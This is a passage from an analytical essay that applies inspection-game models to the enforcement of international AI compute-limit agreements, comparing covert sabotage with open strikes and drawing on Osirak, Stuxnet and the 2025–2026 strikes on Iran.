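With detection at 40 percent and false alarms at 20 percent, the formula gives a response rate of 125 percent, but the rate can't exceed 100 percent. Even if every alarm brought a strike, diverting would be worth $-1$ to the suspect and complying $-2$. The suspect would still do better by diverting, because false alarms would bring strikes so often that complying would protect it too little.

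If the suspect gains $g$ from an unanswered diversion and loses $L$ when struck, a policy of striking after every alarm deters it only when

$$\frac{L}{g} \ge \frac{1-h}{h-f}$$

For the 40 percent source, the loss from a strike must be at least three times the gain from diversion, but here it is only twice the gain. The required loss grows without limit as the false-alarm rate approaches the detection rate. If the two rates are equal, diversion doesn't make an alarm more likely, so no punishment can deter it.

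With these payoffs, adding strikes when there has been no alarm doesn't help, because a strike harms guilty and innocent states equally. In the remaining equilibrium, the enforcer strikes whether or not there is an alarm, and the suspect diverts because it will be bombed anyway. This equilibrium also exists when the enforcer has better sources, but in that case it disappears if a strike harms a guilty state even slightly more than an innocent one.

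The enforcer also has to guess what the suspect stands to gain. If the true gain is 8 instead of 5, an enforcer with the strong source must answer 60 percent of alarms to deter diversion. If it answers only 45 percent, the suspect will certainly divert. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) describes an earlier, admittedly ad hoc method of maximizing "excess deterrence" when the other side's payoffs are uncertain. Answering more alarms than the best guess requires is a reasonable precaution, but it means more strikes on innocent states.

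### Inspector leadership

If the enforcer could commit in advance to answering slightly more than 45 percent of alarms from the strong source, the suspect would do better by complying and would never divert. The enforcer's expected loss would fall from 8.6 to 2.7. Game theorists call this inspector leadership, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) traces it to Michael Maschler's work in 1966. The inspector commits to the same random schedule it would use without commitment, and the other side obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain.

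The drawback in the strike example is more wrongful strikes, since every state the enforcer hits is now innocent. With the strong source, wrongful strikes rise from 4.2 to 4.5 percent of all cases. With the weak source, they rise from 18 to 25 percent, even though the enforcer's expected loss falls from 27 to 15.

The commitment is hard to keep for the same reason. If the policy works, the government knows that the suspect has almost certainly complied even when an alarm comes, but it has to bomb the site anyway to protect its reputation. A later government may not feel bound by the policy, and government lawyers may not allow the strike. The suspect will also find it hard to check the policy, because a handful of alarms over several years is too few to show whether the government responds to 45 percent of them or 20 percent.

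Commitment is much easier when the inspector is choosing whom to visit. A treaty body can publish the odds, draw sites by lottery and send a team, and an innocent host loses little more than a day's work and some privacy. The timing needs to be random as well. Von Stengel studies a game in which the inspector has a limited number of visits and the other side can count them. In the simplest case, the suspect plans a single violation, and an inspection in the same month always finds it. The suspect gains 1 if nobody inspects that month and loses 1 if somebody does. Over twelve months, his formula gives the suspect an expected gain of 0.85 if the inspector has one visit, 0.55 with three and 0.18 with six, compared with a certain gain of 1 with none. An inspector with one visit should have only a 1 in 13 chance of using it in the first month, because once it is gone the suspect can violate safely.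 A compute-limit agreement with a small yearly quota of challenge inspections would have this weakness, so it would need another way to cover the months after the last visit.

Better equipment lets an inspector make fewer visits. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, asks what keeps an agreement alive when verification is imperfect and no third party enforces it, and arrives at several paradoxes of information. One is that "the better the verification technology, the less often it will be employed". The solution that Kolokoltsov and colleagues give for a game without false alarms shows how this can happen. There the inspector checks with probability

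$$\frac{\text{gain from violating}}{\text{chance that a check succeeds} \times (\text{gain} + \text{fine})}$$

If the suspected state gains 5 from undetected cheating and loses 10 when caught, the inspector inspects 67 percent of the time when each inspection has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation, and 42 percent of the time when that chance is 80 percent. A fall in the number of inspections under an agreement could therefore mean either that inspectors have become better at detecting violations or that funding for inspections has ended.

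### The innocent state that keeps its doors closed

So far the suspected state has had no way to prove its innocence. An innocent state could let inspectors in, but that might expose military or commercial secrets. In the strike example, an innocent state that refuses inspection loses an average of 2.5 if the enforcer has the weak intelligence source and 0.45 if it has the strong one. If inspection would expose secrets worth 1, the state will let inspectors in when the enforcer has the weak source and refuse when it has the strong one.

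*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a state can build a bomb, refrain and keep its sites closed, or refrain and open them. Its rival's intelligence is right with probability $\alpha$ whether or not there is a bomb, and the rival decides whether to attack a closed site. Some states would lose little by opening their sites, while others would lose so much that they would rather be attacked. The rival can't tell which kind it faces.

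The rival behaves quite differently on either side of a dividing line,

$$\bar\alpha = \frac{1-v}{1-v+w}$$

where $w$ is the value to the state of having no bomb and being left alone, and $v$ is the value of having no bomb and being attacked. The scale runs from 0 for a state attacked while it has a bomb to 1 for a state that has one and gets away with it. When intelligence is more accurate than $\bar\alpha$, the rival never attacks after an all-clear and sometimes holds back even after an alarm. When it is less accurate, the rival attacks after every alarm and sometimes after an all-clear. (If $v$ is at least $1-w$, the rival is always cautious.) On this scale the strike example has $w = 2/3$ and $v = 0$, which puts the line at 60 percent. For a source that is equally reliable about guilty and innocent states, that is also the accuracy below which no response rate deters.

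A government with worse information attacks more because its attacks are more likely to hit a real bomb. The other side knows that the information is poor, so it is more likely to build one.

In the paper's numerical example, $w$ is 0.15, $v$ is 0.10, intelligence is right 80 percent of the time, and nine states in ten have high costs of opening. The paper prints the dividing line as 0.818, but its formula gives 0.857. The error doesn't matter here because 80 percent falls below both. A high-cost state builds a bomb 82 percent of the time. If it doesn't build one, it still has a 50 percent chance of being attacked, and most of those attacks come after the rival's intelligence has correctly reported that there is no bomb.

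Raising the accuracy to 95 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, puts the rival on the cautious side of the threshold. The overall probability of a bomb falls from 74 percent to 6 percent, and an innocent state with closed sites is attacked less than 5 percent of the time. The low-cost state, which opened its sites before, now keeps them closed because the remaining risk of attack is too small to justify even a modest cost. As intelligence improves, refusing inspectors becomes normal for innocent states and is therefore weaker evidence of guilt.

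The suspected state also benefits when its rival watches it more accurately, and Jelnov and colleagues note that it might deliberately leak information to that rival. A state that can't show inspectors its code could let foreign intelligence see its power bills. But a guilty state would also leak carefully chosen information.

Jelnov and colleagues think their model may explain Saddam Hussein's refusal to cooperate fully with inspectors before 2003, since he believed that admitting weakness would encourage Iran and Israel. In the later paper *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser consider a leader without a bomb who wants to be attacked because an attack would win him support at home and abroad. Threatening such a leader with a strike is counterproductive.

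### Ambiguity as a substitute for weapons

A state may also refuse inspections so that others will think it stronger than it is. Baliga and Sjöström model a small power that can try to acquire advanced weapons and a big power that may attack it. The big power may be a dove that never attacks, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is unarmed. There is a small chance that the small power is "crazy", meaning it might share its weapons with terrorists. Inspectors can tell without error whether the small power is armed, but not what it intends.

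If inspections always reveal the truth, an unarmed state invites attack from every opportunist, so in the cases the paper concentrates on, the state always tries to arm. If nobody inspects, opportunists hesitate because the state might have weapons. That doubt protects the state even if it builds none, so it may decide not to arm. An armed state also stays quiet, because announcing its weapons would make it look like the crazy type.

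When the ordinary small power is undecided about arming, the probability of an attack equals the cost of the weapons programme divided by what the power can expect to gain from it in a war. If the programme costs 40 percent of that expected gain, the probability is 40 percent. The power would arm if the probability were higher and would not if it were lower.

Ambiguity about weapons doesn't always help the big power or the small one. If weapons are cheap, the small power will probably arm regardless, and an opportunistic big power would rather know whether it has. If they are expensive enough, the small power won't arm even under inspection, so ambiguity has no advantage for the big power. At costs in between, every type of big power can be better off without inspections. The small power may still suffer, because some opportunists will attack it when it is armed, which they wouldn't have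 done if they had known about its weapons.

In the model of Jelnov and colleagues, uncertainty can have the opposite effect. While the rival's intelligence is above a threshold of accuracy, a state becomes more likely to build a bomb as that intelligence gets worse. Below the threshold, a further loss of accuracy makes the state less likely to build, because the rival attacks more often even when it detects no bomb. The attackers' motives also differ between the two models. The rival wants to destroy existing weapons, while the opportunist wants to attack a state that has none.

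### Preventive war under uncertainty

Like Jelnov and colleagues, Debs and Monteiro assume in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that the stronger side attacks to prevent a shift in power. They argue that most large, rapid shifts come from decisions to invest in arms, not from economic growth. If everyone could see those decisions, there would be peace, because a state won't make an investment that it expects to provoke a preventive war (Monteiro, *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*). If the investment might go undetected, a state is tempted to present the new weapons as a fait accompli. Its adversaries know this and may strike without conclusive evidence.

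Their case of perfect transparency corresponds to the strike example with 100 percent detection and no false alarms. There, a credible threat to answer one violation in three is enough to deter violations, so the enforcer never has to carry it out. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what satellites miss suggest that monitoring of compute is far from perfectly transparent.

| Model | Who wants to attack, and when | What better information does |
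|---|---|---|
| Wittman | Nobody; each side decides whether to keep an agreement and whether to check | Reduces how often the parties use the verification technology |
| Jelnov and colleagues | A rival, if the state has a bomb | Makes attack less likely, and makes innocent states less willing to open up |
| Baliga and Sjöström | An opportunist, if the state is unarmed | Can make the weaker state more likely to arm |
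| Debs and Monteiro | A rival, to stop a shift in power | Prevents war when it is complete |

### Which assumptions suit compute

An enforcer of a compute-limit agreement has no reason to bomb a state for complying, so its motives are closer to those in Jelnov and colleagues and in Debs and Monteiro. Baliga and Sjöström's opportunist becomes relevant if a hidden project could produce something that deters attack, such as a powerful cyberweapon. A state without one might then want its rivals to suspect that it had one, which would give it a reason to refuse inspectors besides protecting secrets. This is conjecture, since none of these papers deals with AI.

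Baliga and Sjöström assume that inspections impose little burden and are never wrong, which is doubtful for a data centre where proof of compliance may reveal military work. The high-cost state in Jelnov and colleagues' model fits this problem better, except that it would rather lose its facilities than open them. Few governments would accept an air strike to keep a chatbot's design secret, though many might accept an embargo. In the model, a state can also clear itself completely by opening up, but a state accused of hiding chips can't, because the missing chips could be in a building nobody has thought to inspect. Opening up therefore helps such a state less than it does in the model, and we should expect more innocent states to refuse.

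Jelnov and colleagues also treat the accuracy of intelligence as fixed, but a state that diverts chips can split them among small buildings or mask their heat. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe an older inspection game in which the violator picks the method that is hardest to detect and the inspector designs its test against the worst case.

In the strike example, concealment leaves the suspect worse off once the enforcer learns of it. Suppose the suspect finds a way to cut detection from 80 to 60 percent while false alarms stay at 10 percent. Until the enforcer finds out, the suspect can divert every time and gain 0.9 on average, instead of losing 0.45 as before. Once the enforcer knows, it answers 63 percent of alarms instead of 45 percent, and the suspect loses 0.63 on average. Innocent states with the same technology suffer this loss too. States being watched could therefore benefit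 from a ban on methods of concealment if they expect their rivals to learn about the methods eventually.

The assumption that fits AI enforcement worst is that the attacker has little to fear from retaliation. The attacks in Jelnov and colleagues' paper are limited strikes on a weaker state. If a strike carries a risk of war that adds 50 units to the enforcer's loss, whether the suspect is guilty or innocent, the threshold for striking rises from 0.43 to 0.79. With the strong source, the suspect then diverts 31 percent of the time instead of 8.6 percent. If the risk adds 100 units, the enforcer loses 120 by striking a guilty state and only 100 by tolerating the diversion. The enforcer will then never strike, however good its intelligence, and a suspect that understands this will always divert.

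## Covert disruption compared with open force

An enforcer that is too afraid of war to bomb a data centre might still be willing to spoil the training runs inside it. In the example with three responses, covert disruption was the best choice at probabilities of diversion from 0.20 to 0.69, but those figures left out the chance that somebody finds out who did it. The two ways of damaging a project also differ in other respects:

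| | Covert disruption | Open force |
|---|---|---|
| Delay caused | Usually months, unless the enforcer repeats it | Months to years for what it destroys, little for what it misses |
| Risk of escalation | Lower while both governments keep quiet | Higher, because leaders have to answer in public |
| Signal to others | Reaches the target at most | Reaches every party to the agreement |
| Legal exposure | Hard to prove, and hard to defend once proven | Immediate condemnation, but the attacker can plead self-defence |
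| Reversibility | The enforcer can stop, though code may spread | Owners can rebuild, but nobody can revive the dead |
| Loss of sources | Uses up the access that made it possible | May end inspections |

International law treats covert disruption and open force more alike than the practice of governments suggests. The UN Charter forbids the use of force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and this applies to secret attacks too, although secrecy makes a breach harder to prove. Secrecy also deprives the attacker of its best defence, because a state that claims self-defence must report its action to the Council, and it can't do that while denying the action. Lawyers still disagree about whether spoiling data without breaking equipment counts as force. Michael Poznansky, a political scientist, argues in his book *In the Shadow of International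 Law* (2020) that governments often act covertly to hide that they are breaking rules they want others to keep. An enforcer has an unusually strong motive of this kind, since its complaint is that the suspect broke a rule.

The example gives a loss of 15 for disrupting an innocent state and 60 for striking one, mainly because disruption can be reversed. If the evidence turns out to be wrong, the enforcer can stop interfering and the owner can rerun the spoiled work.

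### What the risk of exposure does to the choice

Suppose exposure adds 10 units to the enforcer's loss if the diversion was real and 40 if it wasn't. A guilty state that complains of sabotage has to explain its secret data centre, while an innocent one can show everybody that it suffered an attack for nothing. With a chance of exposure $e$, covert disruption has an expected loss of $40 + 10e$ against a real diversion and $15 + 40e$ against an innocent state. It is better than accommodation above the first of these probabilities and better than a strike below the second:

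$$\frac{15+40e}{75+30e} \qquad\qquad \frac{45-40e}{65-30e}$$

| Chance of exposure | Range in which covert disruption is best |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20–0.69 |
| 10% | 0.24–0.66 |
| 25% | 0.30–0.61 |
| 50% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Above 63% | None |

At 63 percent the two thresholds meet at 0.43, where an enforcer with no covert option would switch from accommodation to a strike.

A higher risk of exposure can lead the enforcer to either restraint or open force, depending on how likely it thinks diversion is. If it puts the probability of diversion at 0.30, it should give up sabotage and tolerate the suspect once the chance of exposure passes 24 percent. At 0.47, it should continue sabotage until the chance of exposure reaches 56 percent, and then bomb the site. A suspect that gets better at detecting sabotage can therefore make an air strike more attractive to the enforcer.

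The chance of exposure probably depends on whether the suspect is guilty. An innocent state will call in outside experts and publish what they find, while a guilty one would rather hide both the disruption and its own violation. Suppose the chance of exposure is 20 percent for a guilty state and 80 percent for an innocent one. If guilt and innocence are equally likely, the average is still 50 percent, but the losses become 42 and 47, and covert disruption is no longer the best response at any probability of guilt. An enforcer will miss this if it asks its intelligence service only for the overall chance of exposure.

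If sabotage causes a delay of only a few months, the enforcer has to repeat it, and the cumulative risk of exposure grows. Ten operations that each carry an independent 10 percent risk of exposure have a 65 percent chance of at least one exposure.

These results depend heavily on the penalty for being caught attacking an innocent state. If that penalty were an extra 20 units instead of 40, covert disruption would be the best response between 0.41 and 0.45 even if exposure were certain.

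### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

A covert attacker can be exposed to its target or to the public, and the consequences differ. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. Washington detected them but said nothing, and according to a review in Lawfare, the secret lasted until the United States declassified its intelligence documents half a century later. In *Secret Wars* (2018), Austin Carson attributes such silences to a shared fear of escalation. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2019), Carson finds that most attempts at concealment fail among the governments involved, which know who is fighting, and that the secrecy mostly applies to the public.

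H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* sets out the book's two-part argument. Secrecy hides an intervention from hawks at home, who might demand more force even at the risk of a catastrophic war. It also signals to the other side that the intervention will stay limited. Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, explains that a rival that detects the intervention but doesn't use it for propaganda signals that it doesn't want to escalate either. Syria's silence after Israel bombed al-Kibar fits this pattern.

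If Carson is right, the 40 extra units come mainly from public exposure. A suspect that privately works out who spoiled its training run may still prefer to say nothing, so an enforcer should worry more about press coverage than about the suspect's security engineers. But the evidence comes mostly from wars in third countries, where neither great power was attacking the other's territory. A government that finds foreign code in its own flagship data centre has more reason to retaliate. The Hudson Institute's reviewer also notes that Carson doesn't claim that fear of escalation explains all wartime secrecy.

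Hiding covert action from the public has become harder. In *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, Joseph and Poznansky (2018) studied declassified American military and electoral interventions against foreign governments during the Cold War. They found that leaders were less likely to choose covert action over the alternatives when the target country had dense communications networks, and the result held for five measures of those networks. They suggest that Cold War-style covert operations may be a thing of the past.

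Any country with enough AI chips to worry an enforcer has dense communications networks. But Joseph and Poznansky's data cover coups, elections and armed men, all of which have many witnesses. The CIA's *Covert Action Reconsidered* points out that covert action once had to stay small to remain deniable, and that relative anonymity online now allows much larger operations. Joseph and Poznansky's finding is also about what leaders chose, so it is better evidence that leaders feared exposure in connected countries than of how often exposure occurred.

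An operation can also come to light without a leak. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2025) models audiences that draw conclusions from circumstantial evidence, and such evidence would be plentiful here. Few governments would have both the motive and the skill to sabotage a hidden AI project. Suppose observers think there is a 30 percent chance that the enforcer is sabotaging a project, and that the project has an 80 percent chance of failing if sabotaged and a 10 percent chance otherwise. If it fails, they should raise their estimate of the chance of sabotage to 77 percent, even without direct evidence.

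Joseph and Malis find that governments can hide covert action behind a public measure that achieves little, because observers may attribute the result to the public measure. They illustrate this with the CIA's overthrow of the Guatemalan government in 1954, and their 2026 draft adds Eisenhower's symbolic break in relations with Cuba while the CIA was preparing an invasion. In the example, if observers thought an embargo had a 40 percent chance of stopping the project, they would lower their estimate of the chance of sabotage to 46 percent. A weak embargo might therefore be worth imposing just to hide covert action, and outsiders should be slow to credit sanctions when a project stalls.

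### Can hidden action deter?

Deterrence requires the suspect to expect a response, and Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue in *Covert Communication* that even a secret response can deter. They say governments have used covert action to convey intentions and coerce adversaries, as in Richard Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia, and that other governments can understand and believe such messages. A critic writing for the scholars' forum ISSF replies that the same behaviour could show weak resolve, because covert operations cost less than open ones and a government doesn't have to account for them publicly.

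The inspection game supports the critic on the price and the two authors on the principle. The suspect responds to its own estimate of what follows an alarm, and it doesn't matter whether anybody else shares that estimate. If it gains $g$ from an unanswered diversion and loses $L$ when the enforcer responds, it complies as long as it expects a response to at least this share of alarms:

$$r = \frac{g}{hg + (h-f)L}$$

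As before, $h$ is the chance of detecting a real diversion and $f$ is the chance of a false alarm. With the strong source and a gain of 5, a strike that makes the suspect lose 10 units has to follow 45 percent of alarms. Sabotage that removes the gain and makes the suspect lose another 2 units would have to follow 93 percent.

Hidden action can therefore deter, but only if the suspect is almost certain that it will happen. That certainty is hard to create with a method designed to look like an accident. The enforcer could leave a recognisable trace or tell the suspect privately, but either would reduce its deniability. Even then, the warning would reach only the suspect, whereas an open response would also warn other states that are thinking about hiding chips.

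An enforcer may also need to promise not to use sabotage, because a state that lets inspectors map its data centres wants some assurance that the map won't help saboteurs. Spaniel and Poznansky (2018), in *Credible Commitment in Covert Affairs*, ask how a leader can make such a promise believable when nobody can watch for violations. Their model has an executive, a watchdog such as a legislature, and a potential whistleblower. The outcome depends on the revelation cost, which is the punishment the executive suffers if the operation is exposed.

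When that cost is low, the executive acts regularly whatever the others do. When it is high, fear of whistleblowers alone prevents the operation. In the middle range, the executive acts only sometimes, and the watchdog can't tell when, so it sometimes investigates an executive who has done nothing. Investigations take up staff and political capital whether or not the executive has acted. A leader in that position may prefer to raise the penalty and make whistleblowing easier. Poznansky and Spaniel (2018), in *The Logic of Credible Commitments in the Covert Sphere*, interpret Gerald Ford's 1976 reforms this way. After Watergate and revelations about assassination plots, Ford outlawed political assassination and set up an Intelligence Oversight Board.

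An enforcer could similarly make it a crime for its own agencies to sabotage any data centre under inspection, while leaving undeclared sites outside the ban. Suspects would then have a reason to declare their chips. A president's order gives limited reassurance, however, because a successor can weaken it. Poznansky and Spaniel suggest this may have happened after 2001, when Congress and the public gave the White House more freedom and George W. Bush tried to reduce the board's powers.

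### A capability that may work only once

Secret access to a suspect's computers is a perishable asset. The owner may find it after the enforcer uses it, or may close it by accident in a routine update before the enforcer has used it at all. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, treat the choice of moment as a trade-off between these two risks. They call the chance that a capability survives a year of use its stealth, $S$, and the chance that it survives a year without use its persistence, $P$. The stakes vary unpredictably from year to year, and the owner of the capability uses it only when they reach some threshold $T$. If $q$ is the chance of that in any year, $G$ the average stakes when it happens, and $w$ the weight on next year's gains compared with this year's, the capability is worth

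$$V = \frac{qG}{1 - wP + qw(P-S)}$$

In their illustration, the roll of a die sets the stakes each year, and $w = 0.9$. If persistence is 0.8 and stealth is 0.4, the best policy is to use the capability on a roll of 3 or more, which makes it worth $V = 5.77$. Using it reduces the owner's expected future gains by $w(P-S)V$, or about 2.1, so a roll of 2 is slightly too low to justify use. If persistence is only 0.1 and stealth is 0.05, the owner should use the capability at once, whatever the stakes, because it will soon be useless anyway. High stealth also favours early use, because the owner can expect to use the capability again.

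Waiting makes more sense when the highest stakes are rare and enormous. If the six rolls are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the threshold in the same example rises from the third level to the fourth. On this reasoning, an enforcer that fears one catastrophic training run far more than a dozen ordinary violations should save its best access for that run. Its access might well last, since Axelrod and Iliev cite a finding that only 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in two web browsers were independently rediscovered over three years. But they expect a growing market for such flaws to shorten their life, and AI systems that search software for flaws will probably shorten it too.

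The model assumes that the attacker knows the current stakes, but an enforcer may not even know whether the hidden cluster exists. It also treats future stakes as independent of what the attacker does, although stopping a project early might prevent the dangerous run altogether. Its most useful lesson is that covert disruption can sacrifice the future value of the access it uses. If that loss is 5 units, the range in which covert disruption is best shrinks from 0.20–0.69 to 0.27–0.62, even with no risk of exposure. The same access may also be the enforcer's best source of intelligence. At a 30 percent probability of diversion, the strong source in the earlier example was worth 7.5 units, and an enforcer that reveals such a source through sabotage loses that value as well.

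Open economic pressure can lose its effect in the same way. In September 2010, China, which supplied 97 percent of the world's rare-earth exports, halted its shipments while Japan was holding a Chinese trawler captain. Japan released him within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have waited for a more important dispute. A chip embargo over a minor breach of a compute-limit agreement could likewise lead the suspect to make its own chips before a serious breach occurs.

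### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel acknowledged the attack, and the UN Security Council, including the United States, condemned it unanimously. Iraq was already at war with Iran and didn't retaliate.

The Osirak raid destroyed its target and for years served as the standard example of a successful preventive strike. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who used Iraqi sources, reached a more mixed verdict in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). Before the attack, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm decision or a dedicated programme. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme and released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention to lead it.

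The new programme relied on enriching uranium, which was slower and technically harder than using a reactor. Inspectors and French technicians had been able to visit Osirak, but nobody outside Iraq was watching the new sites. Braut-Hegghammer concludes that by 1991, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi defector, claimed that the effort grew from 400 people to 7,000 after the raid. Some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons proved unreliable, so these figures may be too.

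Defenders of the raid can answer that the slower route delayed Iraq and that the Gulf War of 1991 then ended the programme. This may be right, though Israel could not have planned on Iraq invading Kuwait. No one knows how far Iraq would have got with the reactor intact.

A strike can provoke the project it was supposed to stop, and the threshold formula can include this risk. Suppose a strike has an even chance of provoking a hidden programme that adds 60 units to the enforcer's loss. The expected loss from striking then rises by 30 whether or not the suspect was guilty, and the threshold for choosing a strike over accommodation rises from 0.43 to 0.64. The effect could be stronger for computing power than for uranium. Unlike a reactor, chips that survive or that the state buys later can be spread across many buildings too small for satellites to detect reliably.

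### Iran from Stuxnet to June 2025

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium-enrichment plant, while hiding the cause from the operators. In 2012 the *New York Times* journalist David Sanger reported that the United States and Israel had built it together, though neither has formally acknowledged it. Axelrod and Iliev write that it went undetected for 17 months and temporarily disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges.

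Estimates of the delay range from about six months to two years. Sanger reported that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years. Axelrod and Iliev think about six months is more likely, since the worm affected only a fifth of the centrifuges and Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with a "limited number" of centrifuges. Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, pointed out in 2013 that Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period when the worm was supposed to have reduced it.

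The operation also had drawbacks its planners probably didn't expect. The worm spread to computers around the world, which exposed it and, as Axelrod and Iliev note, broke a precedent against industrial sabotage by cyberattack. Iran launched its own cyberattacks soon afterwards. One reached 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, though Axelrod and Iliev report that the company had cleaned up within four days. This retaliation was mild and roughly in kind.

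Iran responded differently to later covert attacks. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's former weapons programme, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered higher enrichment and less access for inspectors. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level so far and close to the 90 percent used in weapons. Iran was not reacting only to the attacks, since it also wanted relief from American sanctions, but they did not frighten it into stopping.

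Inspectors lost access after covert attacks too. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the agency's board dated 4 June, records that inspectors have been unable to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021. By the time anyone bombed Iran openly, the agency had gone four years without knowing how many centrifuges Iran had or where they all were.

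Open attack came in June 2025. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and on 22 June the United States struck three nuclear sites. Accounts of the damage differed widely:

| Who | What they said about the June 2025 strikes |
|---|---|
| President Donald Trump | They "obliterated" the programme |
| Israel's Atomic Energy Commission | They set it back by many years |
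| The Pentagon, in July | They set it back by one to two years, probably closer to two |
| An early US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked to the press | They set it back by months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | Iran could be enriching again within months |
| Ayatollah Ali Khamenei | They achieved nothing significant |
| Iran's foreign ministry | They badly damaged the facilities |

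Politicians on each side had reasons to exaggerate, and their own officials contradicted them. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Rebuilding large enrichment plants would take years, but a few hundred surviving centrifuges in a small hall could further enrich Iran's existing material. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials said that enrichment had stopped because of the damage, while the uranium enriched to 60 percent had probably survived. The IAEA estimates that stockpile at 440.9 kg, which by the agency's standard is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further.

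A strike on a data centre would leave the same ambiguity. The enforcer could photograph the wreckage and count the destroyed buildings, but it would not know whether the suspect had first copied the trained model, which fits on a few disks, or removed some of the chips.

### What inspectors could no longer see

Before June 2025, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg article published in The Business Times in November 2026. The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June, and Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. A new inspection agreement, signed in Cairo in September, lasted ten weeks. Iran ended it on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium.

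*IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and that inspectors were due to see it the next day. The bombing began before they could visit. Seventeen months later, the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains any uranium, which the visit would have shown.

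The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks between Washington and Tehran in Geneva. The IAEA's June report, relying on commercial satellite images, describes damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz, severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab, and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, drawing on Reuters, notes that the agency's findings had hardly changed since just before the war. The new attacks may have done little to the nuclear programme, or the agency may only have been unable to see what they did.

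Open force also led to much heavier retaliation than Stuxnet did. In June 2025 Iran fired on Israel and on an American base in Qatar (Alvira, *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, 2026). Iran warned of the attack on the base beforehand and killed nobody there, so an open exchange can stay limited if both sides want it to. The restraint lasted eight months, and on 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East (Brookings, *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, 2026). Iran's state media said the one in Bahrain had supported American military and intelligence operations. A state that bombs data centres to enforce a compute-limit agreement should expect the other side to target its own data centres, which are just as hard to hide and protect.

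Fighting wound down in April, but inspectors did not regain their earlier access. In the period covered by the IAEA's June report, they visited only Bushehr, although the agency lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes hadn't touched. On 9 September the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes action by the Council as unlikely because Russia and China, which have vetoes, opposed the resolution. Iran's ambassador said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", and its president offered to accept verification as part of a wider deal.

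When the agency issued its next report, dated 13 November, it still could not locate the 440.9 kg or another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Grossi wrote that he could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, according to The Business Times. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that he proposed a gradual return to inspections. The US State Department, meanwhile, was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, including some of the kind that inspectors had once collected routinely. Iran complained that the reward might tempt inspectors to spy.

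None of this proves that Iran has restarted a weapons programme. The agency saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, which could mean that workers were moving uranium or clearing rubble. Refusing inspectors is also weaker evidence of guilt after an air raid than before one. If a guilty state would refuse 95 percent of the time and an innocent state that had recently been bombed would refuse 90 percent of the time, a refusal would raise a 0.20 probability of diversion only to 0.21.

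Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the authority of International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors as legal cover for their attacks, and military action followed the agency's findings twice in 18 months. The IAEA points to resolutions of its member states under which any armed attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates international law. But a state deciding whether to register its data centres under a compute-limit agreement would notice the sequence of findings and attacks more than the resolutions.

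An enforcer comparing sabotage with a strike should therefore account for the possible loss of inspectors. If they are worth the same 7.5 units as the strong source, and a strike would end their visits while sabotage would not, the threshold for preferring a strike rises from 0.69 to 0.81. The true difference is probably smaller, because covert action also reduced the agency's access after Fakhrizadeh's death.

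## The dispute over deterring AI projects by sabotage

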